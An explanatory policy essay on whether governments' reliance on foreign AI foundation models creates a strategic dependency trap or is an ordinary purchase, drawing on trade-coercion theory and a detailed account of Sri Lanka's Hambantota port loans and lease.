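# Foreign Foundation Models: Strategic Dependency or Cheap Infrastructure?

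## What it means to rely on a foreign foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model that its maker trains once on broad data and that many people then use for many tasks, such as answering questions, translating or writing software. The training is generally self-supervised, as the United States Studies Centre's *Why Australia shouldn't pursue sovereign AI* explains. The model learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. A user can then fine-tune the model for a particular job by giving it a smaller amount of further training.

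Training a foundation model is very expensive, but fine-tuning an existing one is fairly cheap. CSIS's *An Open Door* treats this gap as a strong reason for poorer countries to adapt existing models. The gap also helps explain why a small number of companies train the leading models and almost everyone else uses them. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, so a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Britain that wants a strong model will usually take one from abroad. Few governments make a single choice for everything. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) describes national strategies that use commercial models for routine work and seek more control over models for critical work.

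Governments, companies and scholars disagree about whether relying on a foreign foundation model is a strategic danger or an ordinary purchase. The answer depends partly on how the user accesses the model, because that determines what the user would still have if the supplier stopped providing it.

### Three ways to use a foreign model

The simplest way to rely on a foreign model is to use it on its maker's computers. OpenAI (2026), the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced in May that Malta would offer its citizens a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, once they had completed a course written by the University of Malta. Those who take up the offer have an account and any text they save from it, while OpenAI keeps the model and the machines and decides which version they use. The announcement did not include the price of a second year.

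A user can also reach a model through a cloud company, which rents out computing power. The British government does this for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions on topics such as tax, benefits and driving. The chatbot uses Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, when the chatbot was still in trials, describes the system. For each question, the system searches an index of about 100,000 government web pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages, and gives the relevant passages to Claude, which writes an answer from them. The answer then goes through a further model check before it reaches the user.

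For GOV.UK Chat, the British government holds the index, the software that runs each step, the stored questions and answers, and a set of test questions with ideal answers for judging quality. It does not hold or train the model, Claude, and its staff watch constantly for changes by the supplier that might affect the service. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team built the system so that it could move to newer models.

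ChatGPT and the Claude behind GOV.UK Chat are hosted models, which run on their owner's or a cloud company's computers. Users reach them over the internet, so the owner or the cloud company can stop access remotely. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported that a US government order in June suspended access to two Claude models.

The remaining way to rely on a foreign model is to download it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. Singapore's state-funded language model, SEA-LION, is one example. In May 2026 AI Singapore, the national programme that develops it, released a version built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes how the team improved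 the model's command of seven regional languages, including Burmese, Malay and Thai, by training it to imitate a much larger model, also from Alibaba's Qwen family.

The finished model is a 34.4-gigabyte file, smaller than many video games, and runs on a single data-centre chip. Its licence lets anyone use it, change it and sell products built on it. A ministry with a copy can keep running that version for as long as it has suitable hardware, whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides. Alibaba keeps the original training data and the skill and equipment to make the next version. An American supplier is also involved, since AI Singapore's published speed tests used Nvidia chips.

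### How much reliance there is

The British chatbot is official and prominent, but few people were using it at launch. In the seven weeks between its unadvertised release in March 2026 and its public launch in May, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) put the app's registered users at 563,000 in May, so about 1.4 percent of them had tried the chatbot. If Claude had become unavailable the week of the launch, people would have gone back to searching the website.

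The plans are bigger than that. In the launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government says some of its call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. It says the helplines will stay open to those who need them. The reliance would become serious if departments cut their phone staff because of the chatbot, since they could replace a model faster than they could rehire the staff.

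The best count of open-weight model use comes from Hugging Face, the website where most developers share these models. Hugging Face (2026) found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year, more than those of any other country, including the United States. Developers on the site had also built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. These figures measure interest more than dependence, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly and about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Singapore is a firmer example of dependence, because a public body there has spent its own money on a Chinese model and built its national language project on it. Even so, Singapore does not rely on that model alone, since AI Singapore released a sister model built on Google's Gemma at the same time.

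Hugging Face also reports that interest in an open model peaks almost as soon as it comes out and lasts about six weeks on average. This could mean that users treat models as interchangeable, but the average does not separate users who switch to a rival from those who move to the same maker's next release.

Price is a large part of the attraction. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that Chinese labs charge far less for their high-end products than foreign competitors do. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. But according to the same paper, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 59 percent of the world's capacity in very large data centres, so a user of a Chinese model may well be running it on an American company's machines.

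### The case that cheap models build a trap

Some fear that relying on a foreign model is a dependency trap, in which a supplier makes an offer cheap so that the buyer cannot leave and must later grant concessions. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) gives perhaps the most careful version of this argument. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, accepts that users control a model they have downloaded, but sees the danger in the chips, cloud services, software tools and trained staff needed to use it, all of which Chinese companies sell or supply. Alibaba, for example, gives Qwen away partly to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud.

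As a country adapts models from one family and its engineers get used to working with them, switching becomes harder over time. The copy on the ministry's server still works, but it falls behind as the technology advances, and the ministry needs the next release, which only the maker can provide. Sharma writes that China's power in telecom lay "in being the supplier everyone must return to", and the same could become true of AI.

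In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin and Lai, two researchers at the Hudson Institute in Washington, expect countries that adopt Chinese AI along with Chinese payment, identity and security systems to give Beijing lasting political leverage. They offer little evidence that this has happened with AI so far. They propose that Washington offer its own package of chips, cloud, software, training and finance. This closely resembles the approach they warn against, though they say the aim is to leave countries free of any "single authoritarian technology ecosystem".

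The same reasoning applies to any foreign supplier, not only a Chinese one. In September 2026 the founder of GOV.UK, the government website whose chatbot runs on Claude, warned that Britain risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of foreign technology companies (Koopman, 2026). Amit Shukla, an official in India's foreign ministry, said of AI rented from abroad that "anybody can feel very upset about you and switch it off" (ThePrint, 2026). James Landay of Stanford University observes in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that countries get locked in to American companies very easily and find it expensive to change.

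Some American writers recommend this openly. Lu and Winter-Levy, at the Carnegie Endowment, want the United States to establish its cloud services and models abroad before Chinese ones can spread. They count it as an advantage that Washington could later restrict cloud access. In return for help with data centres, they would ask governments for commitments such as following American export controls and removing Chinese network hardware from sensitive systems. This is a think-tank proposal, not a record of what Washington has done, and a condition agreed at the start is milder than a threat made later. Still, the proposal combines a cheap offer, difficulty of leaving, a way to cut off access and a list of requests, with the United States as the supplier.

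Enrique Dans, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), makes a version of the argument that is critical of both countries. He writes that the most effective dependence is "not one that is imposed, but one that seems rational". If he is right, a government could become dependent through a series of purchases that were each sensible at the time.

### The case that models are cheap and replaceable

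Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. According to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026), he told a policy conference in August 2026 that infrastructure such as larger models and more chips "eventually gets commoditised", becoming a standard good that many sellers offer at similar prices. On this view, the lasting value lies in applications, the services that companies build on top of models, and India should focus on those. He made a similar argument in Business Today's *If India has $50 billion to spend* (2024), calling foundation models "not the best use of your money" and saying that a country with that sum should spend it on computing power and AI cloud services. He would therefore have India own computing infrastructure but buy or download models.

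The strongest support for this position is that the alternative has poor prospects. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, concludes that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals and energy through chips to models and skilled people. Governments that try may pay for systems that perform worse and then sit idle. The study discloses that both institutions receive money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all profit when other countries rent their services. It does not call reliance harmless, and it advises countries to map their dependencies and use several suppliers. In a report summarised in TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for AI sovereignty are doomed, analyst says*, the Boston Consulting Group reached a similar conclusion about national models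 and suggested that governments issue vouchers instead, as South Korea is trying.

Canada has a $2 billion plan for sovereign AI computing, and India has a $1.25 billion AI mission. In *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (2025), Wayan Vota, who writes about technology in poorer countries, says he thinks programmes like these deepen the dependence they promise to end. Landay's observations at Stanford help explain how, since most firms that sell "sovereign" AI still use Nvidia chips, American cloud partners or foreign models. A government can therefore spend a great deal and still have a foreign supplier.

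One objection is that what works for one customer may not work for a country. *The Wrong Scale*, an essay by a product consultant who switches between American and Chinese coding tools as the job requires, calls that flexibility rational for an individual but the wrong scale for thinking about India. A tax office with a tested system, trained staff and a legal duty to be accurate cannot change tools in an afternoon, as a consultant can. The June suspension strengthened the objection in India, where it reopened the argument about building on other people's models, as Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) describes.

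The two camps disagree less about the present than their language suggests. Sharma calls today's dependence on Chinese models "shallow" and says that a ministry able to retrain on an American model next quarter is still just choosing between suppliers. Nilekani could agree with this, but they differ over whether it will stay true. Sharma expects leaving to become harder as adapted models and habits accumulate, while Nilekani expects competition between suppliers to keep models interchangeable.

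### Why people compare models to loans and telecom networks

Both comparisons come from China's recent record as a supplier. Since 2013 its Belt and Road Initiative has financed and built ports, roads and networks in other countries. Critics accuse Beijing of debt-trap diplomacy, which means lending to countries that cannot repay in order to take assets or political influence. Their usual example is the Sri Lankan port of Hambantota. Cronin and Lai directly connect this "debt trap" to an AI "tech trap". Telecom equipment is a closer match. Huawei became the world's largest maker of it with the help of Chinese state credit, and now also sells AI chips and cloud services, often in the same countries. Sharma notes that when seven US senators urged the Commerce Department to look into Chinese models, they invoked the federal programme that pays to remove Huawei equipment from American networks.

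Unlike a model, a loan creates a debt that the borrower owes for years, whether or not the port ever earns anything, and that the lender can enforce by contract. A government that downloads Qwen owes Alibaba nothing. One that rents Claude owes for what it has used and anything else it promised in its contract, but can otherwise stop paying when it stops using the service.

A radio mast is harder to remove than a file of model weights. To change suppliers, a phone company must send crews to replace the equipment at each site, while a ministry can delete the file in seconds. Sharma concedes this about the weights but argues that the comparison holds for the data centres and chips around them, which do have to be installed somewhere. Physical installation also protects the buyer a little. If the supplier's government turns hostile, the mast will probably still carry calls the next morning, even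 if updates and spare parts dry up later, whereas a hosted model can become unavailable the same day.

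## When reliance gives a supplier power

If two users lose access to the same hosted model, one might switch to a rival within hours while the other spends months rebuilding, because the model is harder for the second user to replace. Economists explained why this difficulty matters long before companies sold AI.

The founding book on this subject is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examines how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain as much leverage as possible over its neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises his answer to people who thought voluntary trade was politically harmless. Both sides can gain from a trade, but unequal gains give one of them power over the other.

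Suppose a small country sells most of its grain to a large neighbour that gets most of its food elsewhere. The volume of trade is the same for both, but if it stops, the small country has to find buyers for most of its harvest while the neighbour is barely affected. Power therefore depends on how hard it is for each side to replace the other, not on how much they trade. Hirschman advised small countries against doing too much of their trade with any single great power, and invented an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. Competition regulators now use a version of it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

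Modern data support the point that size is a poor guide to power. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Using 2019 data, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) that nearly all of China's power comes from manufactured goods, while much of America's comes from financial services, on which most countries spend little. A government's AI bill is also small beside its other spending, but its size doesn't show how much power the supplier has.

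### Hubs that everyone has to use

Hirschman's theory is mostly about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, add that a state can gain power by controlling a hub, a point in a network that almost everyone has to pass through. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the cooperative whose system banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by what is now Citibank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. Each new member made the system more useful to the others and leaving it less attractive, so the banks came to depend on SWIFT instead.

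A state can use a hub to deny others access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage, so his definition includes pressure that stops short of a cut-off.

Both effects require the state to have legal or physical control of the hub, and laws and agencies at home that let it use that control. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the US government could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for ordering them to shut other states out. The order that suspended two Claude models in June 2026 suggests that the government now has the means to do so, at least for AI.

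A foundation model is probably not itself a hub. Farrell and Newman do not expect their theory to apply to commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. A bank cannot leave SWIFT on its own because it needs SWIFT to reach other banks, but a ministry's chatbot works just as well if every neighbouring ministry uses a different model.

The computing behind the models is a more likely source of supplier power than the models themselves. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts roughly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States, about 15 percent in China and 10 percent everywhere else.

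The United States also depends on foreign suppliers. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell argues that it is no longer the only power with chokepoints. He cites a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

### The most a supplier can demand

A foreign supplier has no legal authority over a buyer, so the buyer will give in to a demand only if complying leaves it better off than refusing. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) bases its measure of power on this limit. The most a supplier can extract is the difference between how well the buyer does with the supply and how well it does without it, using the best alternatives it can find.

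The size of the gap depends partly on how much of the input the supplier controls and how easily the buyer can use something else. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton and colleagues give a formula that combines the two. When a supplier withdraws, the effective price of the buyer's imports of that input is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here s is the share of those imports that the supplier controls, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when buyers can more easily swap one country's product for another's.

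Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for ordinary goods. At that value, losing a supplier that provides 85 percent of imports multiplies the price by about 1.5, and losing one that provides 95 percent multiplies it by about 1.8. For financial services, which are much harder to replace, they use a σ of 1.78, and losing the same suppliers multiplies the price by about 11 and 47.

When an input is hard to replace, the first small alternative protects the buyer far more than later ones do. Clayton and colleagues argue that a rival provider with just 10 percent of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the coercion a dominant power could attempt. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after it invaded Crimea in 2014. This helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

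Several companies in at least two countries sell capable models, so this result seems to favour people like Nilekani, who expect competition to keep models replaceable. But the formula assumes the buyer has had time to rearrange its purchases. Clayton and colleagues say they measure the medium run and leave out the very short run, when existing relationships are hard to replace. Losing access to a hosted model does harm immediately, so a test for AI has to include recovery time.

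### What a cut-off costs

A simple sum does this:

Harm of a cut-off = (loss per month × months until a substitute works) + one-time switching cost + lasting loss from a worse substitute

The loss per month is what the buyer loses each month it has no model in place, such as the cost of extra phone staff. The switching cost covers rewriting software, testing and training. The lasting loss comes from using a replacement that does the job less well.

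The table applies the sum to two imaginary tax agencies that use the same foreign hosted model to answer the public's questions. All the numbers are invented. Only one agency has a fallback, a second model that it has already tested and can turn on quickly.

| | Agency with a tested fallback | Agency without one |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per month with no working model | $4 million | $4 million |
| Months until a substitute works | 0.25 | 9 |
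| Loss while waiting | $1 million | $36 million |
| One-time switching cost | $0.5 million | $6 million |
| Lasting loss, over two years | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| **Total harm** | **$3.9 million** | **$44.4 million** |

Both agencies lose the same model and switch to equally inferior replacements, but one suffers more than eleven times the harm. Waiting accounts for $35 million of the $40.5 million difference. If the fallback costs $1.5 million a year to maintain, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a cut-off, for any reason, is above about 4 percent.

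Suppose the supplier's government threatens to cut off each agency unless it gives a contract to a company from the supplier's country, at an extra cost of $10 million. The agency with the fallback should refuse even if it is certain the threat is real, because losing the model would cost it only $3.9 million. The other agency's expected loss from refusing is $44.4 million multiplied by the probability that the government carries out the threat, so it should give in if it thinks that probability is above about 23 percent.

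The chance that a threatened cut-off is carried out depends on what it would cost the supplier's side. Suppose that side makes the threat to secure a contract worth $15 million to it, but a cut-off would lose it $5 million in fees and another $20 million from other customers who would leave out of fear. Carrying out the threat would then cost more than the contract is worth, and a buyer who knows this can treat the threat as a bluff.

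Such bluffs are more believable than the sum suggests, for two reasons. First, a supplier that carries out a threat has already failed to get its concession, so it seems to take the loss for nothing. But Clayton and colleagues point out that a state that makes many threats over the years may accept a loss on one buyer so that others believe it next time. Second, the company and its government are different parties. If Washington or Beijing orders a cut-off, the company loses the fees and the government gets any concession that follows, so a government may go ahead with a threat that no company would make for itself.

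Frequent threats also weaken a supplier's power. Countries that expect pressure build alternatives in advance, so Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant power can gain by credibly promising to limit its own coercion. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* applies similar reasoning to AI, warning that broad or unpredictable American restrictions could push allies to build their own systems or move closer to China, and that American leverage will last only while the capability gap stays large enough. A smaller gap reduces the lasting loss in the sum above.

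A ministry that runs its own copy of an open-weight model loses the least if the developer withdraws, because it does not have to wait and suffers only the lasting loss.

In other ways the sum can understate the danger. A government can threaten several things at once, and Clayton and colleagues find that joint threats are among the most effective. An agency with an excellent fallback model might still give in if the same government also threatened its country's chip supply or exports. If a whole country lost access on the same day, every user would want a substitute at once. If local machines could not serve them all, each would wait longer than if it alone had lost access.

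### Five links in the claimed trap

Writers who warn of a dependency trap often say little about how it would work. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* argues that China has followed one pattern with its ports and railways, its 5G networks and now its AI, offering other nations an attractive model of order and "then letting dependence do the rest". The trap requires five steps, and the claim could fail at any of them. The supplier must make a deliberately cheap offer, the buyer must become unable to leave, something must trigger the supplier to use its position, the supplier must demand something unrelated, and the buyer must comply.

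A low price alone does not show that an offer is meant to create reliance. Clayton and colleagues show that, in theory, a dominant power might well subsidise its producers so that foreigners come to rely on them. The best evidence of this would be state-funded prices below cost specifically for foreign buyers, along with documents linking the discount to later influence. Equally low prices at home, or a price war with local rivals, would count against the claim. A looser standard would include almost every supplier, from Chinese labs with low prices to OpenAI, with its free year of ChatGPT Plus in Malta.

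Reliance can be dangerous even without a deliberate bargain. Farrell and Newman stress that businesses built the major hubs, such as SWIFT, for efficiency, and that states discovered only later that they could use them for coercion. A buyer should therefore care about the other four links whether or not anyone planned the first.

A buyer's inability to leave is the easiest to measure, because the harm of leaving can be added up before anyone makes a threat. Long delays, high exit fees and failed attempts to switch would confirm it. Evidence that buyers had switched quickly and cheaply would refute it, at least for similar buyers. Complaints about being locked in are weaker evidence, since a customer may stay because the product is good.

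The trigger is the event that lets the supplier act, such as a missed loan payment or a diplomatic quarrel. A contract clause or law that lets the supplier or its government withdraw the service would be evidence of a trigger, and a case where someone used that power would be stronger evidence. There is no trigger if the supplier has no legal or technical means of stopping the service, as with a downloaded model that already runs on the buyer's own machines.

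The supplier's demand has to be for something the buyer does not already owe. A cloud company that suspends a customer for not paying is only collecting a debt. In early 2025 the Trump administration threatened a 25 percent tariff on Colombian goods unless Colombia let American military planes carrying deported migrants land there, which was unrelated to the terms of trade. Letters, leaked cables and accounts from negotiators would confirm a demand of this kind. If no such record appeared after several years of openly hostile relations, that would be evidence against one, though the demand could still have been made privately.

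Compliance means that the buyer did something it would otherwise have refused to do. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withhold financial support while the pound was under attack, and Britain withdrew its troops from the canal. That case has a trigger, an unrelated demand and compliance, and Britain had no ready substitute for American support, so the only missing element is a cheap offer made to create dependence.

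Compliance is also the hardest link to observe, because the most powerful threats are never carried out if the targets give in quietly. Clayton and colleagues tried to get around this by having language models read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, where executives discuss threats that no government has yet carried out. They found that Western firms had largely complied with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Researchers could look for similar evidence in the dealings of governments, but governments have no regular equivalent of earnings calls.

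A case can also satisfy some of the five links and fail others, as Hambantota port or the Huawei removals might. A case with a trigger but no demand needs a different defence from one with both.

### A cut-off without a demand

A supplier can withdraw a model because it has gone bankrupt, because a court has ordered it to, or because its government has decided that foreigners should not have the technology. The user loses the same service in each case, and the calculated harm is the same. But the cut-off is coercion only if someone wants something from the user in return.

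Losing a model because the supplier goes bankrupt can be worse for the user than coercion. Under coercion, the agency without a fallback could give up the $10 million contract and keep its model. When there is no demand to meet, it has nothing to offer and bears the full $44.4 million loss. Good relations with the supplier's country help little in a bankruptcy, so the main protection is to reduce the potential harm in advance.

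European law makes the same distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion as a foreign country applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the European Union or a member state adopt, change or drop "a particular act". The measure must be attributable to a state, so a company's purely commercial decision does not count. Officials must also consider whether the country has a pattern of such interference and whether it is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised. An export ban that a government imposed solely to keep a dangerous capability from spreading would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did in Europe.

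A cut-off can still become coercion later. A government might suspend a model for security reasons, discover that foreign customers will concede a lot to get it back, and then demand an unrelated favour in return for renewed access. Buyers who have seen one cut-off will also take the government's next threat more seriously. In the imaginary example, the agency without a fallback needed to put the chance of a cut-off only a little above one in five for giving in to be the cheaper choice.

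The European regulation allows the Union to retaliate against coercion, but slowly. The Commission's examination can normally take up to four months, and the member states' decision up to ten more weeks, before the Union asks the other country to stop. In that time the agency without a fallback would lose about $25 million. As of January 2026, the Union had never used the regulation, according to *The EU's "Trade Bazooka"* (2026) by the international law firm Sidley.

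## Hambantota: what happened to the port

In the usual account of debt-trap diplomacy at Hambantota, in southern Sri Lanka, China lent money for a port that was bound to fail, then seized it when the loans went unpaid. Jones and Hameiri (2020), in *Debunking the Myth of ‘Debt-trap Diplomacy’*, trace this claim to a New Delhi think tank in 2017. The Indian scholar Brahma Chellaney described Hambantota this way that January, six months before Sri Lanka signed the final lease. In June 2018 the New York Times published "How China Got Sri Lanka to Cough Up a Port", and that October the American vice-president, Mike Pence, accused China of using debt to gain a "forward military base" there.

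Researchers can now test the story fairly precisely against Sri Lankan records. Moramudali and Panduwawala (2022), in *Evolution of Chinese Lending to Sri Lanka Since the mid-2000s*, used right-to-information requests to obtain the loan agreements, cabinet papers and repayment figures.

### Who wanted the port, and who paid for it

D. A. Rajapaksa, the local member of parliament, first proposed a deep-water harbour at Hambantota in the 1970s. His son Mahinda made the port an election promise in 2005 and became president that year. Foreign consultants had mixed views. According to Jones and Hameiri, a study commissioned in 2001 judged the site unsuitable. In 2003 the Canadian firm SNC-Lavalin, paid by Canada's aid agency, recommended that the Sri Lanka Ports Authority build the port with a private consortium, but a change of government ended that plan. In 2006 the Danish firm Ramboll gave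 similar advice. It suggested starting with non-container cargo because Colombo, the country's main port, was already expanding its container terminals.

No private partner came forward. In 2007 the government made an open request for funding and apparently also approached India directly, but only China responded favourably. "It was not a Chinese proposal," Rajapaksa said in 2009, adding that he would gladly have accepted a port from India.

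Chinese companies also pushed for the project, however. China Harbour, a state-owned builder, was repairing Hambantota's fishing harbour after the 2004 tsunami. It lobbied the Sri Lankan government to turn a modest expansion into a huge project, offered free feasibility studies and exaggerated the likely benefits. Sinohydro, also state-owned, wanted the same contract. A former ports minister reportedly told American diplomats that each company had recruited a different brother of the president to press its case, and that the companies ended up sharing the work. Jones and Hameiri treat this rivalry as a sign that Beijing was not directing events, which seems right. But the companies' lobbying also means that the "Sri Lankan initiative" they emphasise was partly a result of Chinese salesmanship.

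In October 2007 the Export-Import Bank of China (China Exim Bank), a state bank that finances Chinese companies' work abroad, agreed to lend $307 million for the port. The loan had a floating rate 0.9 percentage points above what large banks charged each other, or about 6 percent. A year later, before Sri Lanka had made any interest payments, the bank said its own costs had risen and asked to change the terms to either a fixed 6.3 percent or a floating rate with a wider margin. The finance ministry chose the fixed rate because it was predictable, and told the cabinet that finding another lender for so large a project was "not an option". Interest rates then fell sharply. By 2009 the original terms would have cost about 2 percent, a difference of roughly $13 million a year on the full loan.

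Later loans were mostly cheaper. Sri Lanka borrowed $65 million at 6.5 percent in 2009 for fuel tanks, then about $900 million at 2 percent in 2012 and 2013 for the second phase and equipment. Altogether it drew about $1.275 billion at an average of roughly 3.3 percent, compared with 8.25 percent on a government bond it sold to investors in October 2007. Moramudali and Panduwawala also found that the Ports Authority had signed contracts with Chinese builders months before the government signed the loans that paid for them, possibly without competitive bidding.

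### A port that could not pay for itself

Rajapaksa opened the port in November 2010. Ramboll had advised delaying the second phase until the first was earning money, but the government started it anyway. In 2016 only 281 ships called at the port.

According to its accounts, the port earned about 2.0 billion rupees ($14 million) that year, more than twice what it spent on staff, fuel, electricity and maintenance. But loan interest cost 2.8 billion rupees, and a falling rupee added 6.5 billion to the rupee value of its foreign debts. After depreciation of its assets, the port lost 10.9 billion rupees, about $75 million. The Ports Authority had to use its profits from Colombo to pay the lender.

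Rajapaksa's government tried to fix this. In September 2014 the Treasury asked China Exim Bank to extend the loans to 30 years and cut the 6.3 percent interest rate to 2 percent. Four days later the Ports Authority signed an outline deal under which China Harbour and China Merchants Port, a partly state-owned port operator, would hold 65 percent of a company running the container terminal for 35 years. Rajapaksa lost the January 2015 election, and the new government pursued neither plan.

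### The lease and where the money went

The new government had criticised Rajapaksa's Chinese projects, but it was running short of dollars. In June 2016 it agreed a $1.5 billion programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which required it to reduce losses at state companies, including the Ports Authority. The government asked Japanese and Indian firms to lease Hambantota, without success, and lobbied hard in China. According to the ports minister at the time, Prime Minister Ranil Wickremesinghe asked President Xi Jinping for financial aid or for China to take a majority stake. Xi refused but promised to help find an investor.

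That investor was China Merchants Port. Under the agreement of July 2017, it paid $973.7 million for 85 percent of a new company that holds a 99-year lease on the port. It also promised to invest $146.3 million for purposes to be settled with the government. The two sums make up the $1.12 billion usually given in press reports. The Ports Authority kept the other 15 percent and legal ownership of the port.

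The $973.7 million reached the Treasury's account at the central bank in three payments between December 2017 and June 2018, and it counted towards the country's reserves. The government spent about $270 million of it in 2018 and $700 million in 2019 on its general foreign-currency needs, including debt payments. In 2019 it had to repay $1.5 billion to international bondholders.

Sri Lanka used none of the money to pay off the port loans. It paid $57 million on them in 2017, $63 million in 2019 and $107 million in 2020, and still owed about $805 million at the end of 2021. Wickremesinghe later explained in parliament that the port loans carried lower rates than commercial debt, so paying them off would have meant borrowing the same billion dollars again on worse terms.

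Sri Lanka's bookkeeping made the lease look like a swap of debt for the port. Because the Treasury had received the lease money, the Ports Authority removed the loans from its accounts. Its recorded debt fell from 237 billion rupees to 73 billion in 2017, the year a Chinese company took over the port. The Treasury made the repayments but did not add the loans to its own balance sheet. The central bank and the finance ministry's foreign debt office continued to track the loans.

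The loan agreements also contradict the idea of a seizure. Moramudali and Panduwawala found no mortgage on the port, no clause naming it as collateral and no right to take it after a default. In any case, Sri Lanka was keeping up its payments when it signed the lease.

### What Sri Lanka owed, and why it defaulted

Sri Lanka defaulted in April 2022, nearly five years after the lease. That August, Michigan Public (2022) carried a report saying the country had defaulted on the port loans and China had then "foreclosed", which reverses the order of events. The table shows the five largest sources of the government's foreign debt just before the default, using figures from Moramudali and Panduwawala.

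| Source | Share of debt, end of 2021 | Share of payments, 2021 | Average interest rate, 2008–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International bondholders | 36% | 47% | 6.9% |
| China | 20% | 20% | 3.2% |
| Asian Development Bank | 15% | 8% | 0.9–1.6% |
| World Bank | 10% | 6% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Japan | 9% | 6% | 0.9–1.6% |

People who dismiss the debt-trap story often understate China's share of Sri Lanka's debt. Jones and Hameiri put it at 9 percent in 2016, but their figure leaves out loans to state-owned companies, which the 20 percent figure includes. Adding a currency swap from China's central bank would raise the share to 22 percent, but Sri Lanka could not spend that money because its reserves were too low to meet the swap's conditions.

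The causes of the default were mostly domestic. Sri Lanka had run budget and trade deficits for decades and covered them with cheap loans from Japan, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. These loans became scarcer after 1997, when it became a middle-income country, and from 2007 its governments sold bonds to international investors. A bond's principal falls due all at once, so Sri Lanka had to keep selling new bonds to repay the old ones.

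In November 2019 a new government led by Mahinda Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya made large tax cuts, and the pandemic shrank the economy a few months later. Government revenue fell to about 8 percent of national income. Rating agencies downgraded Sri Lanka in 2020 and 2021, which shut it out of the bond market, and the central bank spent its reserves on repayments and on propping up the rupee. Reserves fell from $7.6 billion at the end of 2019 to $3.1 billion two years later, and almost none were usable by March 2022. China lent Sri Lanka more than it collected in those years, so its loans did not drain the reserves.

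### The case that the lending still did harm

The most direct reply to Moramudali and Panduwawala comes from the Sri Lankan development economist Sarvanandan. In *China's Quasi-predatory Lending to Sri Lanka*, he accepts that there was no seizure or debt-for-equity swap in the strict legal sense. He calls the lending "quasi-predatory" because the lender did not properly check whether the port could make money or whether Sri Lanka could repay, and because Chinese companies lobbied politicians aggressively for projects. He compares bond investors to village moneylenders and China to a microfinance company, which is gentler but can still leave its customers in trouble.

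The complaint about checks is strong. In 2006 American diplomats were already warning that an empty port would not bring Hambantota the benefits it needed. Jones and Hameiri themselves explain why a Chinese lender might not care. It depends on the applicant and the builder for information, and it can approve a bad project and still expect its money back as long as the borrowing government guarantees the loan and the builder has insurance, so it can leave a country with a ruinous port without planning to.

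Some of Sarvanandan's other points are weaker. He says the bank raised the rate on the first loan from 2 percent to 6.3 percent after signing, but the rate at signing was about 6 percent. The 2 percent figure is the rate the original terms would have given a year after the change. He also argues that a responsible lender would have insisted that the lease money repay the port loans. That would have made the accounts clearer, but it would have used up dollars that Sri Lanka needed for its bonds.

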